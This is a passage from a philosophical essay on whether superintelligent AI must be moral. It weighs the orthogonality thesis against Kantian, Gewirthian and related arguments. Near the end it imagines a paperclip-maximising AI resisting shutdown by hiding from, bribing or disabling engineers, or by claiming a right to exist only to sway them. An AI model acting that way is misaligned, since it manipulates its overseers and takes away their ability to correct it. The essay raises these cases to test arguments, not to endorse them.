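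Kantians who claim only that a *fully* rational agent would be moral can reject every item on the list, since their view allows an efficient paperclip maximiser. A Kantian who wants to reassure people about superintelligence has to accept the first item for seriously immoral goals, along with the items that follow from it. The fourth is then awkward, because human societies have run slave trades and wars of conquest very competently. This Kantian would have to say that planning ability guarantees morality only somewhere above the human level.

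### Human-level AI

Armstrong next considers which AIs people could build, starting with those at about the human level. In the draft, he said that if people could build such an AI at all, they could build one with more or less any goal. In the published paper, he says only that there would be "extremely little constraint" on its goals.

Armstrong doesn't rely on the easy case of a planner with a replaceable utility function, because neural networks and humans have no separate function to replace. An economist might describe a shopper as maximising some function, but nobody could remove that function from the shopper's head and replace it.

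Armstrong relies more on the range of human motives. If any person has ever had a goal, he argues, people could build an AI with a similar one, most obviously by making a digital copy of that person's brain. Humanity has included saints, serial killers, firefighters and crowds who enjoyed public executions. Builders could then make these motives more extreme, for example by rewarding a copied saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They might even copy a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replace that goal with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe", though Armstrong admits this is more speculative.

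The copied brain is good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, because a copy of a murderer would presumably be as dangerous as the original. It is weaker evidence that anyone could build a paperclip maximiser. Kantians think murderers can recognise moral reasons even when they ignore them, and a faithful copy would share that ability. Changing the charity worker's goal might give us something closer to a paperclip maximiser, but nobody knows whether she would still reason as well afterwards.

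Armstrong next argues that people's instrumental goals vary far more than their final ones. Someone with a gun to their head may want only to stay alive, but they might file papers, walk dogs or bomb villages to do so, without becoming any less intelligent. He proposes putting the gunman and the victim inside a single AI. One part of the program, the gunman, measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the other part, the victim, if there isn't enough. The gunman can be simple because the victim does all the difficult thinking. The whole system pursues G, so it passes Armstrong's test for having a goal.

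The victim inside the system, though, still wants only to survive. Disabling the gunman would satisfy it as much as obeying him, and a more intelligent victim would be more likely to find a way to do so. The design is therefore more convincing for a human-level intelligence than for a greater one. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike victim would soon adopt the gunman's goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. The gunman would then be unnecessary, but only if the machine shared this human tendency.

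Armstrong also suggests extending the range of goals by adding random errors to an agent's code, or by building an "anti-agent" that exists only to frustrate someone else's plans. He concludes that people who could build human-level AI could "nearly certainly" give it any goal that a human can understand. This is too confident, given how speculative some of the methods are, but if even a few of them work, a human-level AI could have bad goals.

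### Incompleteness and convergence

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligence. A superintelligence would have to come from some process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might be unable to produce one with certain goals. Armstrong calls one version of this worry incompleteness, the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. The stronger version is convergence, the claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of present human motives. Incompleteness alone would refute the thesis, but he says people often have convergence in mind.

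The Kantian view requires only incompleteness, because Kantians don't expect all rational beings to want the same things. One superintelligence might study beetles and another might compose string quartets, as long as neither destroyed people to do it. A commenter on Armstrong's draft gave a human example: Smith wants to be an athlete, Robinson wants to be a writer, and neither is immoral. Armstrong admits that his main argument against convergence works less well against incompleteness, so it is weaker against Kantians than against people who expect all superintelligences to share a goal.

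That argument concerns designers who expect convergence and try to prevent it. Suppose a gang wants a superintelligence to run its extortion rackets and hears that very intelligent machines tend to become honest. The gang would try everything to prevent this, including programming the machine not to care about morality. An AI that shared the gang's goals would also try to protect them when it improved itself, since an agent usually has an instrumental reason to preserve its final goals. Convergence is true only if such attempts fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designers know exactly what they are trying to prevent.

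This makes convergence look unlikely, but the gang could still fail despite trying very hard, and one commenter on the draft suggested how. An AI might be unable to improve itself beyond some point without philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise. The same ability might also lead it to decide that one particular goal was right. Armstrong replied that nobody knew enough to rule this out or to call it likely. He asked whether the idea would seem as plausible with "mathematical ability" in place of "philosophical ability".

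The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do, so the same ability might help with both. This is reasonable, and it explains why mathematics might be different. But even if the commenter was right, the resulting goal might not be benevolent. The commenter's example was a philosopher who decides that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary. A superintelligence with that goal might prefer to replace humans with something that feels more pleasure.

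Armstrong also asks why machines that end up with goals their designers didn't intend should all have the same few goals. Mistakes could just as well produce a wider range. He is right about mistakes, but a Kantian expects machines to agree on morality because each has reasoned correctly, just as two people who add up a bill correctly get the same total.

### An Oracle joined to an agent

Armstrong argues that if the orthogonality thesis is false, nobody can build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world. If people had an Oracle, they could attach it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked.

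Suppose the human-level AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It asks the Oracle how many there will be in ten years if it buys a factory, designs a faster machine for bending wire, or persuades a government to subsidise steel. The Oracle answers two million, forty million and three billion. The AI chooses the subsidy, then asks which minister to approach and what to tell her. The Oracle doesn't want paperclips and the AI is no cleverer than a person, but together they can plan how to make paperclips far better than any human could.

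In this example the human-level AI has to think of the options itself, so it might miss the best ones. It could avoid this by asking the Oracle which of all possible plans would lead to the most paperclips. The Oracle would then be searching for plans as well as predicting their results, and a Kantian might say that anything able to do this so well would be a rational agent with moral commitments of its own. Such an Oracle might refuse to help, as a chemist who knows how to make nerve gas might refuse to tell a terrorist how to do it.

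Armstrong finds it counterintuitive that only AIs with certain goals could have a general skill such as prediction, and that they would lose the skill if their goals changed. The Kantian in this example can accept that the skill would remain and claim only that its owner would be selective about whom to help with it. But the Kantian must also claim that nobody could build the parts that predict and search without building an agent who might object. This seems hard to believe about prediction, since a weather model can forecast a storm without any moral concern for the people it will harm. It is easier to believe about an open-ended search for plans, which requires many decisions about what to investigate next.

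### What a denier must accept

Armstrong ends with another list of claims that anyone who denies the thesis must accept. Several amount to the claim that no human oversight could ever keep a superintelligence to a goal people had chosen for it. The table gives the others, with answers from a Kantian who thinks no superintelligence could have a seriously immoral goal.

| What a denier must accept | A Kantian's answer |
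|---|---|
| For some goals, a builder with the goal cannot build a superintelligence that shares it, although the builder can build a superintelligence and one with that goal can exist. | Rejects this, because a superintelligence with such a goal cannot exist. |
| Accidents cannot produce the goal either, and errors do not greatly widen the range of goals. | Accepts this for immoral goals but not for harmless ones. |
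| Nobody can build Oracles or general-purpose planners. | Accepts that nobody can build one that would help with any plan whatever. |
| An AI will always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake. | Claims only that it will respect people whenever its actions affect them. |

The claim about builders seems odd only to someone who already accepts that a superintelligence with the goal could exist. Armstrong thinks his argument from ideal agents establishes this, but a Kantian who rejects that argument has no reason to find the claim odd. The claim about Oracles is the hardest for the Kantian, because it applies to tools that predict and plan as well as to independent agents.

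Cooper raises a different problem in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. All the items on the list could be false, and superintelligences might still tend strongly towards similar motives, as humans do. The items could also all be true, because there might be an undiscovered law connecting intelligence with motivation, and any physical law would have looked wildly improbable to someone who guessed at it long before its discovery. The suggestion of such a law is weak without evidence for it, but Cooper is right that the list doesn't tell us which goals are likely.

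In a passage he later cut from the draft, Armstrong said that the thesis described what people knew before anyone had built an AI. As they learned more about the designers' aims and probable mistakes, the range of goals they should expect would narrow. He predicted that the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" by just before the first AIs, although in theory people could still build an AI with any goal. On this view, we could learn a good deal from trained models about which goals to expect, even if that evidence didn't bear on the restricted thesis.

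### Yudkowsky's stronger version

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, if making paperclips is a manageable task, there is a possible agent that makes them for their own sake. Under the strong form, such an agent also involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, so it wouldn't have to be twisted or inefficient, or have a blind spot that stopped it from thinking about its goal.

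In the article's thought experiment, aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have little trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would still remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips later. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it could be at least as good at answering them. Neither people nor the agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once.

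The example shows that a goal doesn't have to be sensible for an agent to plan well for it. It is less clear that an agent could have paperclips as a final goal as easily as people could want them for money. According to Arbital, the strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they were, and this inability made it worse at thinking in general. A superintelligence that made paperclips for payment would not have this handicap, and could become more intelligent. To refute the strong form, a Kantian would have to show that something like this is true.

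The article also considers the objection that the same style of argument would prove that brilliant minds could believe 2 + 2 = 5. It grants that this is a problem for arguments that appeal to the number of possible minds. But a mind that got its sums wrong would make bad predictions, while one that wanted paperclips wouldn't necessarily do so. This is a good reply if moral mistakes don't interfere with prediction. Kantians compare immorality to inconsistency, but they still have to explain why an immoral machine would be worse at engineering.

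*Orthogonality is expensive* objects to the strong form of the thesis because a fully general system would need prohibitive resources. A system that often meets the same kind of problem can save effort by reusing what it has learned, which makes it better suited to some tasks than others. Real designs will give up some generality for this efficiency. This counts against the idea that engineers can swap one goal for another with no loss of efficiency. It doesn't show that benevolent goals need fewer resources, however, since a system could presumably specialise in weapons as readily as in medicine.

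The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that readers who gave the thesis a 99% chance of being true were far too confident. In his comments on the Arbital article, he wrote that most plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news. For instance, powerful AIs might be able to have stable goals only if those goals were about their own sensory inputs, because their trainers could not properly supervise anything else. A machine might then be able to want a high reading on a sensor but not human welfare, so the orthogonality thesis would be false and benevolent superintelligence would be impossible.

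### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form and convergence in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She thinks that agents' values tend to change as their intelligence grows, without all converging. On her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

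One of her reasons is that values depend on how an agent understands the world. Humans valued friendship and free choice long before they knew any physics, and some people find it unsettling to learn that they are made of particles. They may no longer be sure what free choice is or whether they have it. Similarly, "paperclip" is a natural category for a creature that thinks about offices, but it might be awkward for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Such a mind would have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and its original goal might not determine the answer.

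Taylor also argues that thinking leads people to notice that cases they had valued differently are alike. Someone may believe they would not survive if a machine replaced all their atoms with identical ones, then change their mind when they realise that nothing distinguishes the old atoms from the new. In the comments, she adds that animals that can't do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do.

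A more technical argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't show which combination an agent has. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 to the agent in rain and 2 in dry weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 and 6. The expected values are 5 and 3, so the agent takes the umbrella. Another agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but values every outcome in the rain half as much. Its expected values are 3⅓ and 2. Both are a third lower than the first agent's, and the same would be true of any other option, so the two agents will always make the same choice. Taylor infers that if intelligence limits what an agent can believe, it probably limits what an agent can value too. She doesn't consider this her strongest argument, and it seems weaker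 than the others, because someone who could inspect how the agents worked might be able to tell their beliefs from their values.

Taylor's arguments count against the strong form, but the restricted thesis probably survives them. One commenter argued that a highly intelligent agent could still have any coherent set of values that fitted a realistic picture of the world. Taylor herself rejects convergence, roughly because something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. She guesses that intelligence nearly fixes values, leaving them about three degrees away from full convergence, while the commenter guessed sixty. She admits that it's unclear what she is measuring.

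Neither guess implies that a very intelligent agent's values would be good or bad for people. Taylor denies that her thesis implies that superintelligences are morally good, and she thinks it is probably impossible to align one with current human values. If she is right, people have less control over a superintelligence's values than Yudkowsky hoped, and showing that greater intelligence improves an agent's values would still require a separate argument.

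## The Kantian case that a fully rational being is a moral one

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that understanding and good judgement can do great harm if the person using them has a bad will, and that a villain's cool head makes him more dangerous. He said that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth as instructions, because both work perfectly. Bostrom could accept all of this. If Kant's view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the conflict must come from his further claim that reason limits which ends an agent may pursue.

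### From acting on reasons to the moral law

The argument for that claim has five main steps.

1. Things in nature behave according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, whereas someone who returns a lost wallet may do so because she thinks people should return what isn't theirs. Kant calls this ability the will, and he equates it with practical reason.
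2. A being with a will acts on maxims. A maxim is the agent's own principle, which says what it will do and for what purpose, such as "I will promise to repay a loan that I can't repay, in order to get money".
3. The will is free from given desires. A rational being can want something and still ask whether to pursue it, so the desire alone doesn't settle what it does.
4. A free will still needs a law, because a will without one would act at random. If the law came from a desire or from someone else's orders, the will would not be free, so it must give the law to itself. Kant calls this autonomy.
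5. Such a law can't tell the agent to pursue something it merely happens to want. All it can require is that the agent's maxims could be laws for everyone. This is the categorical imperative: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law.

A categorical imperative applies to an agent whatever it wants. Most practical advice is what Kant calls hypothetical. "Take the early train" applies to you only as long as you want to arrive by nine. A paperclip maximiser follows many hypothetical imperatives about steel and factories. Kant has to show that it would also be subject to a categorical one, even though it only wants paperclips.

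Step 3 is the most doubtful one for a machine, because it's hard to say how anyone knows that their will is free. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant argued that a being that decides what to do must regard itself as free while deciding. Three years later, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote that pure reason proves its own reality "by fact" if it really does move us to act, and he argued instead that we know of our freedom through the moral law. His example is a man whose ruler threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not know whether he would be brave enough to refuse, but he knows that he could, because he knows that he ought to.

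This later argument convinces only someone who already feels the force of duty. A machine that had never felt it could read the example, predict what people would say about it, and find no reason to think its own reasoning was missing anything. The earlier argument is more promising, because a machine might also have to treat a decision as open while making it. But the machine might only be deciding how to make more paperclips, without ever considering whether to make them.

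Step 5 is also open to question. Suppose a machine gives itself the law that everyone should make as many paperclips as they can. This law applies to all agents, whatever they want, so it seems as universal as Kant's. Kant would answer that paperclips matter only to someone who happens to want them, so the law rests on a desire. That is a good objection to the machine's law, but it doesn't show that the requirement to act on universal maxims rests on anything firmer than a desire. To show that, Kant relies on the claim that this requirement is all that remains once we take away every particular desire.

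### Bound by the law and obeying it

Kant thought that moral commands hold with absolute necessity. He argued that they therefore can't rest on human nature, which we learn about from experience and which could have been different. If the rule against lying rested on human sympathy, for example, it would not apply to a creature that had none. Kant concluded that moral commands must come from reason alone, and that they therefore apply to every rational being. That would include a machine if it was rational in his sense.

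The conclusion is that the moral law *binds* all rational beings, not that they all obey it. Kant contrasts the human will with a holy will, such as God's. A holy will does what reason requires without struggle, so it makes no sense to tell it what it ought to do. Human beings have desires that conflict with reason, so they experience the law as a command and often break it. Kant observes that when we break it, we don't usually want everyone else to do the same, but make an exception for ourselves, perhaps "only for this once".

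A superintelligence might therefore be like God or like us. If it is like us, it might recognise that it ought not to take people apart and do it anyway because it wants paperclips, just as humans do wrong out of greed. Kant holds that a *fully* rational being would be moral, where "fully" means that reason alone determines what the being does. He gives no argument that becoming better at planning brings a being closer to this condition, and his example of the cool-headed villain suggests that he would have doubted it.

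### The universal-law and humanity formulas

To apply the universal-law formula, an agent imagines a world in which everyone acts on its maxim and asks whether it could will that world while still acting on the maxim. Kant's best-known example is the false promise. If everyone who was short of money made promises they didn't intend to keep, nobody would believe such promises. The maxim would then defeat itself, because a false promise would no longer get anyone a loan.

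In another of Kant's examples, a man who is doing well decides never to help people in trouble, though he won't harm them either. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this, and might even do better than when people chatter about kindness and then cheat each other. But he thinks the man can't will such a world, because he may someday need help himself. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in calling this a volitional inconsistency and the false promise a conceptual one.

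The test resembles the Golden Rule, which Kant criticized. He pointed out that many people would gladly go without help from others if that excused them from giving any, and that a criminal could use the rule to argue with the judge sentencing him.

The humanity formula requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A customer uses a baker as a means of getting bread, but not merely as a means, because the baker has agreed to the sale and has her own reasons for making it. Someone who borrows money on a false promise does use the lender merely as a means, because the lender would refuse if he knew the truth. In a note to his translation of Kant, Allen Wood explains that "humanity" here means rational nature, including the ability to set ends and find means to them. The formula would therefore protect a rational machine as well as people.

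Kant's argument for the formula starts from the claim that each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself. Since every other rational being does so on the same rational grounds, each has to recognise the others as ends too. Kant adds that if I really treat someone as an end, I must make their ends my own as far as I can. A superintelligence that followed this principle would not just leave people alone but help them pursue their ends, so it would be benevolent to a considerable degree.

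Kant considered the formulas versions of a single law. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) counts five of them and accepts that they all give the same results, which is one reason for applying only the universal-law formula to AI. Kant's later use of the formulas makes their equivalence doubtful. Wood notes that in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant derived the duty to help others from the idea of universal law, but fifteen other ethical duties from the humanity formula.

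### Testing the paperclip maximiser's maxim

Suppose a paperclip maximiser acts on the maxim "I will use people as material to make as many paperclips as possible." The humanity formula forbids this because the machine treats people like scrap metal, and they could not share its purpose.

The formula also forbids less direct harm. A machine with no use for human bodies might still flatten towns to make room for factories. It would not be using the inhabitants as a means, since it would have preferred the land empty, but it would be ignoring their ends. McDonald's example of a self-driving car is a harder case. Everyone has agreed that when a crash is unavoidable, the car may swerve into pedestrians if they are outnumbered by the people inside. McDonald says that the car treats the pedestrians merely as a means. This is debatable, because their presence doesn't help the passengers, and the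 drivers at least gave some thought to everyone's safety when they made the agreement. The paperclip maximiser considers the inhabitants only as obstacles.

McDonald doubts that a machine could apply the humanity formula, because it would have to recognise persons. Even software that could perfectly distinguish humans from everything else would lack the moral concept of a person, which philosophers have defined in conflicting ways. This is a serious problem for anyone programming today's machines. A superintelligence, however, would presumably know that people make plans and care how they turn out, so it would find it easier to recognise them than to value them.

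Kant's argument for the formula also depends on the assumption that every rational being regards its own existence as an end in itself, which isn't true of the paperclip maximiser. It values itself only as a means of making paperclips, and would turn itself into paperclips once it had used up everything else. It can therefore treat people as material without holding them to a lower standard than itself. Kant might reply that an agent can't set ends at all without valuing its own rational nature, but this needs a separate argument, which Korsgaard later tried to supply.

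#### How the universal-law test depends on description

It is much less clear that the maxim fails the universal-law test. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, translated the test into formal logic so that a machine could use it. Philosophers disagree about what Kant meant by a contradiction, and Olson distinguishes three readings:

- On the logical reading, an action is wrong if nobody could even conceive of it in a world where everyone did it.
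- On the teleological reading, an action is wrong if making it universal would conflict with purposes that rational agents have by nature.
- On the practical reading, an action is wrong if it would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone with that purpose did it.

Olson adopts the practical reading, partly because the logical one has trouble showing that violence is wrong. Promising depends on a custom that could collapse if everyone made false promises, but people could still kill one another in a world full of murderers.

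The procedure turns a maxim of the form "I will do A for purpose P" into the law "everyone who wills P does A". It then adds some facts about the world and checks whether willing the law contradicts acting on the maxim. In one of Olson's examples, a candidate plans to murder a rival to get a job and hold it securely. If every candidate did this, somebody would murder her too, and murder would no longer get her a secure job, so the maxim fails.

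Olson doesn't discuss paperclips, but we can test the machine's maxim with the same procedure. If everyone who wanted as many paperclips as possible used people as material, doing so would still produce paperclips, and the others' efforts would further the machine's goal. The maxim contains no contradiction, so the procedure permits it. The murderer's maxim fails because only one person can have the job, whereas any number of agents can add to the world's stock of paperclips. The result changes if we describe the machine's action in other ways.

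| The machine's maxim | What happens if everyone with that purpose acts on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use people as material, to make as many paperclips as possible | People still become paperclips | Passes |
| Destroy all rivals, to have secure control of the world's steel | A rival destroys the machine | Fails |
| Use every rational being as material, to make as many paperclips as possible | Another agent uses the machine as material | Fails, if an agent can't will its own destruction |
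| Rearrange nearby matter, to make as many paperclips as possible | Matter still becomes paperclips | Passes |

The maxim about every rational being fails only because Olson's logic includes a rule that an agent must be alive to will anything. An agent must be alive when it wills something, but it doesn't follow that it must will its own survival. A soldier can will a victory that he won't live to see, and a machine that cares only about paperclips could will a future without itself, provided that someone else made the paperclips.

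The maxim about nearby matter describes the machine's plan accurately but leaves out the people. Olson notes the same problem with a murderer who "destroys a collection of cells", and grants that finding the right description probably takes moral judgement. An agent can also add details to its maxim until it applies to hardly anyone else, and Olson leaves the circumstances of the action out of maxims to prevent this. A Kantian can reasonably insist that any honest description of the machine's plan must mention that the matter includes people, but a machine that didn't already think people mattered would have no reason to mention them.

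The duty to help others also looks weaker when we apply it to a superintelligence. Olson proves it from the assumption that every rational agent needs somebody's help to stay alive, because we all need care as infants and doctors when we are ill. Kant's version depends on the chance that the man who won't help others will one day need help himself. A superintelligence that could repair and defend itself might never need human help, and it could then will a world in which nobody helped anybody. Kant's argument for benevolence would therefore be weakest for an agent whose benevolence people relied on. The humanity formula doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the agent needs.

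### Chalmers's morality explosion

Chalmers considered what would follow for machines if Kant was right. He began from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines will be able to design one better than itself, and so on, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". With Kant's view added, the argument goes like this:

1. There will be an intelligence explosion, which will produce superintelligence.
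2. Intelligence goes with rationality.
3. Rationality goes with morality.
4. The intelligence explosion will therefore bring a morality explosion, and superintelligent systems will be "supermoral" too.
5. So we can presumably expect them to be benign.

Chalmers doubts several parts of this argument. Someone might say that a system can be intelligent without being rational, which would defeat premise 2. Kant may also have meant a special sort of rationality, "infused already with morality". Premise 3 is then easy to accept, but the argument works only if premise 2 uses "rationality" in the same sense, and there is no obvious reason why an intelligent machine would be rational in that sense.

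Chalmers's definition of intelligence makes premise 2 harder to defend. To avoid disputes about whether machines really think, he stipulates that intelligence depends entirely on what a system does or would do. But Kant cared about *why* an agent acts. He wrote that good conduct is "contingent and precarious" unless the agent does what is right because it is right. A machine might keep all its promises only because people would otherwise switch it off. It could score perfectly on every test of intelligence without being rational in Kant's sense.

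Even if both premises are true as loose generalisations, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose that across all the machines people might build, the correlation between intelligence and rationality is 0.6, where 1 would mean that they always rise together in step and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Suppose the correlation between rationality and morality is also 0.6. The correlation between intelligence and morality could still be as low as

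0.6 × 0.6 − √(1 − 0.6²) × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

so the more intelligent machines could be slightly *less* moral on average. When the two correlations are equal, they have to be above about 0.71 to guarantee that intelligence and morality rise together at all. Chalmers gives no figures, and nobody knows what they would be. Kant's claim about fully rational beings doesn't help either, because it says nothing about beings that are only partly rational.

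Chalmers, who leans towards Hume, adds that one could reject Kant's claim about reason and morality, but he doesn't think it's as simple as many discussions of AI suggest. In a footnote he says that designs which keep a system's goals separate from its reasoning are certainly possible, "at least in limited systems". It isn't obvious to him that all AIs will have such a design, that humans have it, or that it would be an effective way to build AI. A Kantian could accept that a chess program has a goal it can't question and still deny that this design would work for a superintelligence. Chalmers offers no evidence that it wouldn't, so the Kantian view might be true of superintelligence, but his footnote gives us little reason to think it is.

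### Convergence through knowledge

The October 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog suggests how knowledge might make the desires of all rational beings converge, as its looser version of the Kantian view predicts. Whatever a superintelligence's goals are, it will want knowledge to help achieve them. It won't be satisfied with our shallow understanding of the universe and will try to find out why the universe exists. It might then discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might make it give up its old goals. Since a machine may be able to reprogram itself, it could change its goals much more thoroughly than a human being can.

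The last part of this account is the weakest. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to study physics, and perhaps theology. If it learned that the universe had a purpose, it would also consider how this affected paperclip production. The essay says only that cosmic knowledge would "perhaps" change every rational agent's desires, and it doesn't explain how.

This is also very different from Kant's view, because he didn't think people needed to learn about the universe to know their duty. He wrote that ordinary people without training in philosophy can easily reach sound moral judgements. If he was right, a superintelligence would have no great advantage over a sensible farmer in knowing that it shouldn't lie, and it's hard to see why a huge increase in intelligence would produce a morality explosion. Intelligence would help it apply the moral law to complicated cases, but the paperclip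 maximiser's case is simple.

Kant also did not think morality could be based on discovering a purpose in the universe. An agent that took its goals from such a discovery would be following a law from outside itself. Kant called this heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, and considered it the source of all false moral principles. He wrote that even Jesus must meet our own standard of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. A superintelligence that found a God would likewise have to ask whether this God was good, and it would already need a moral standard to answer.

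If the essay's view is right, superintelligences that know enough should end up with similar desires, so two that share all their knowledge but keep very different final goals would be evidence against the essay's view. Kant's view allows such differences, so it would not be undermined by them.

### Whether a machine could be rational in Kant's sense

Sanwoolu argues that AI systems can't be moral agents of the kind Kant described because they lack both sides of Kantian freedom. The negative side is independence from outside causes, and the positive side is the ability to govern oneself by a moral law. An AI's behavior follows from its design, its training data and the objectives its makers chose, so its law comes from outside. Even an AI programmed with Kant's own principles wouldn't be autonomous, since it would have no choice but to follow them.

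If this is right, Kant's argument doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser. The machine would be a thing rather than a person, and it could not be irrational. The blog essay allows for this, saying that a machine with no rational sophistication could still be superintelligent in practice if it were extremely efficient at manipulating the world to get what it wants. Sanwoolu hopes to align AI with Kant's universal-law test without making it a moral agent. This may be a sensible project, but the machine's good conduct would come from its designers rather than its intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

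A Kantian can reply that a mind's origins don't settle whether it is free. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape them, so if a machine can't be autonomous because engineers made it, it's hard to see how people can be. Kant thought that human actions, considered as events in time, follow from earlier causes like any other events. He placed our freedom outside the order of events that science can observe. On that view, reading a machine's code couldn't prove that it lacks freedom, just as a brain scan couldn't prove that a person does.

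This reply, however, makes freedom impossible to detect in anyone else. I may be certain of my own freedom because I am aware of my duty, and I assume other people are like me, but a machine might be nothing like me. If it wrote movingly about duty, it might only be imitating the many people who have done so.

Some philosophers understand freedom in a way that's easier to check. McDonald mentions Harry Frankfurt, for whom a person is a being that has desires about its own desires and can act on them, and R. Jay Wallace, who thinks the ability to respond to reasons is what distinguishes persons. Both abilities could exist in a world where everything has a cause, so it seems that a machine could in principle have them. This would not have satisfied Kant, who said that if our freedom only meant that ideas inside us cause our actions, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device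 that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. But a modern Kantian can disagree with him about this and keep the rest of the argument.

On this more modest account, a machine that could ask whether its final goal was worth pursuing, and change course for good reasons, might well count as a rational being. The humanity formula would bind it, so it would be wrong for it to use people as material. It might still do so, just as people do wrong. A machine that was brilliant at making paperclips but never asked why it should make them would not meet even this modest standard. Kant's argument would give it no reason to stop, unless becoming that good at planning requires the ability to question one's goals. Gewirth and Korsgaard assume less about the agent, starting from commitments they think any agent takes on simply by acting for a purpose.

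## Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments that every agent is committed to morality

Gewirth argued that consistency requires anyone who acts for a purpose to grant rights to everyone else who does. Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything must value rational beings, and also that the moral law is part of what it is to act at all. If either is right, the argument should apply to a paperclip maximiser, which seems to act for a purpose.

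### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Gewirth published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) and conducted it from the agent's own point of view. He doesn't begin by claiming that anything is good or that anyone has rights. He asks what an agent has to accept once it admits that it is acting for a purpose. The main steps, adapted from the summary that the Hungarian researcher András Kornai (2014) gives in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, are these:

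1. I do something voluntarily for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to act on it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so other agents ought not to interfere with them.
6. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
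7. Every agent with purposes therefore has the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect as well as their own. The rights are "generic" because they protect what action in general requires. They would forbid enslaving a pianist, since a slave can pursue hardly any purposes of her own, but they wouldn't entitle her to a piano.

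### Needing freedom and having a right to it

The early steps of Gewirth's argument apply to the paperclip maximiser fairly easily, though there is some doubt about whether it acts voluntarily. Kornai thinks that a machine has the essential features of agency if it is capable of nondeterministic computation, which roughly means that its program can leave more than one next step open. This is too generous, because a program can leave open several routes through a maze without choosing to be in the maze. But Gewirth's argument applies only to agents, so let's suppose that the maximiser is one.

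The maximiser can also agree that it needs to keep running and to be free to act. Kornai compares this step with Bostrom's account of instrumental goals, on which agents with very different final goals would all have reason to protect themselves. But most people want to do some things themselves, such as climb a mountain, whereas the maximiser wants there to be paperclips, whoever makes them. It needs freedom and well-being in order to act, but its goal might be achieved without it acting. If people had a better paperclip machine that needed spare parts, for example, the maximiser would offer its own.

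*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends Gewirth's focus on what agents in general need. It argues that a prudent agent identifies with the role of a generic agent, and so claims the goods that any agent needs rather than those its own projects require. This makes sense for people, whose projects change. A girl who wants to be a violinist may want to be a vet ten years later, and she will need her freedom either way. The maximiser has one project and doesn't expect to have another, so it has much less reason to think of itself as a generic agent.

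An agent that accepts that its freedom is a necessary good can still refuse to claim a right to it. Gewirth held that any agent who refuses contradicts itself. A course handout, Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), sets out an indirect proof that starts by supposing that other people have no duty to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then it is permissible for them to interfere, so it is permissible for me not to have freedom and well-being, which contradicts my earlier claim that I must have them.

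But "must" and "permissible" can refer to different standards. Suppose I must keep my queen to win a chess game, and the rules permit you to take it. I can believe both without contradiction, because the first is about what I need and the second is about what the rules allow. Similarly, the maximiser can believe that it must stay switched on to make paperclips without believing that anyone has a duty to leave it on.

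Brown defends the step in *Alan Gewirth* by arguing that an agent who doesn't regard interference as impermissible in effect accepts that others may damage or destroy its ability to act, which is inconsistent with its claim to be an agent. This would be a good reply if "accepting" meant agreeing to the interference. But an agent can resist interference without having any view about whether it is permissible. People board up their windows against a hurricane without thinking that the hurricane has a duty to stay away. The maximiser could likewise hide from people, bribe them or disable them.

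Gewirth's defenders might answer that people, unlike hurricanes, can understand a demand and comply with it. That would make demands very useful to the maximiser, and "I have a right to exist" might be the most effective thing it could say to an engineer who was about to switch it off. But it would say this to influence the engineer, just as it might offer a bribe, and it wouldn't have to believe it.

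### From my agency to yours

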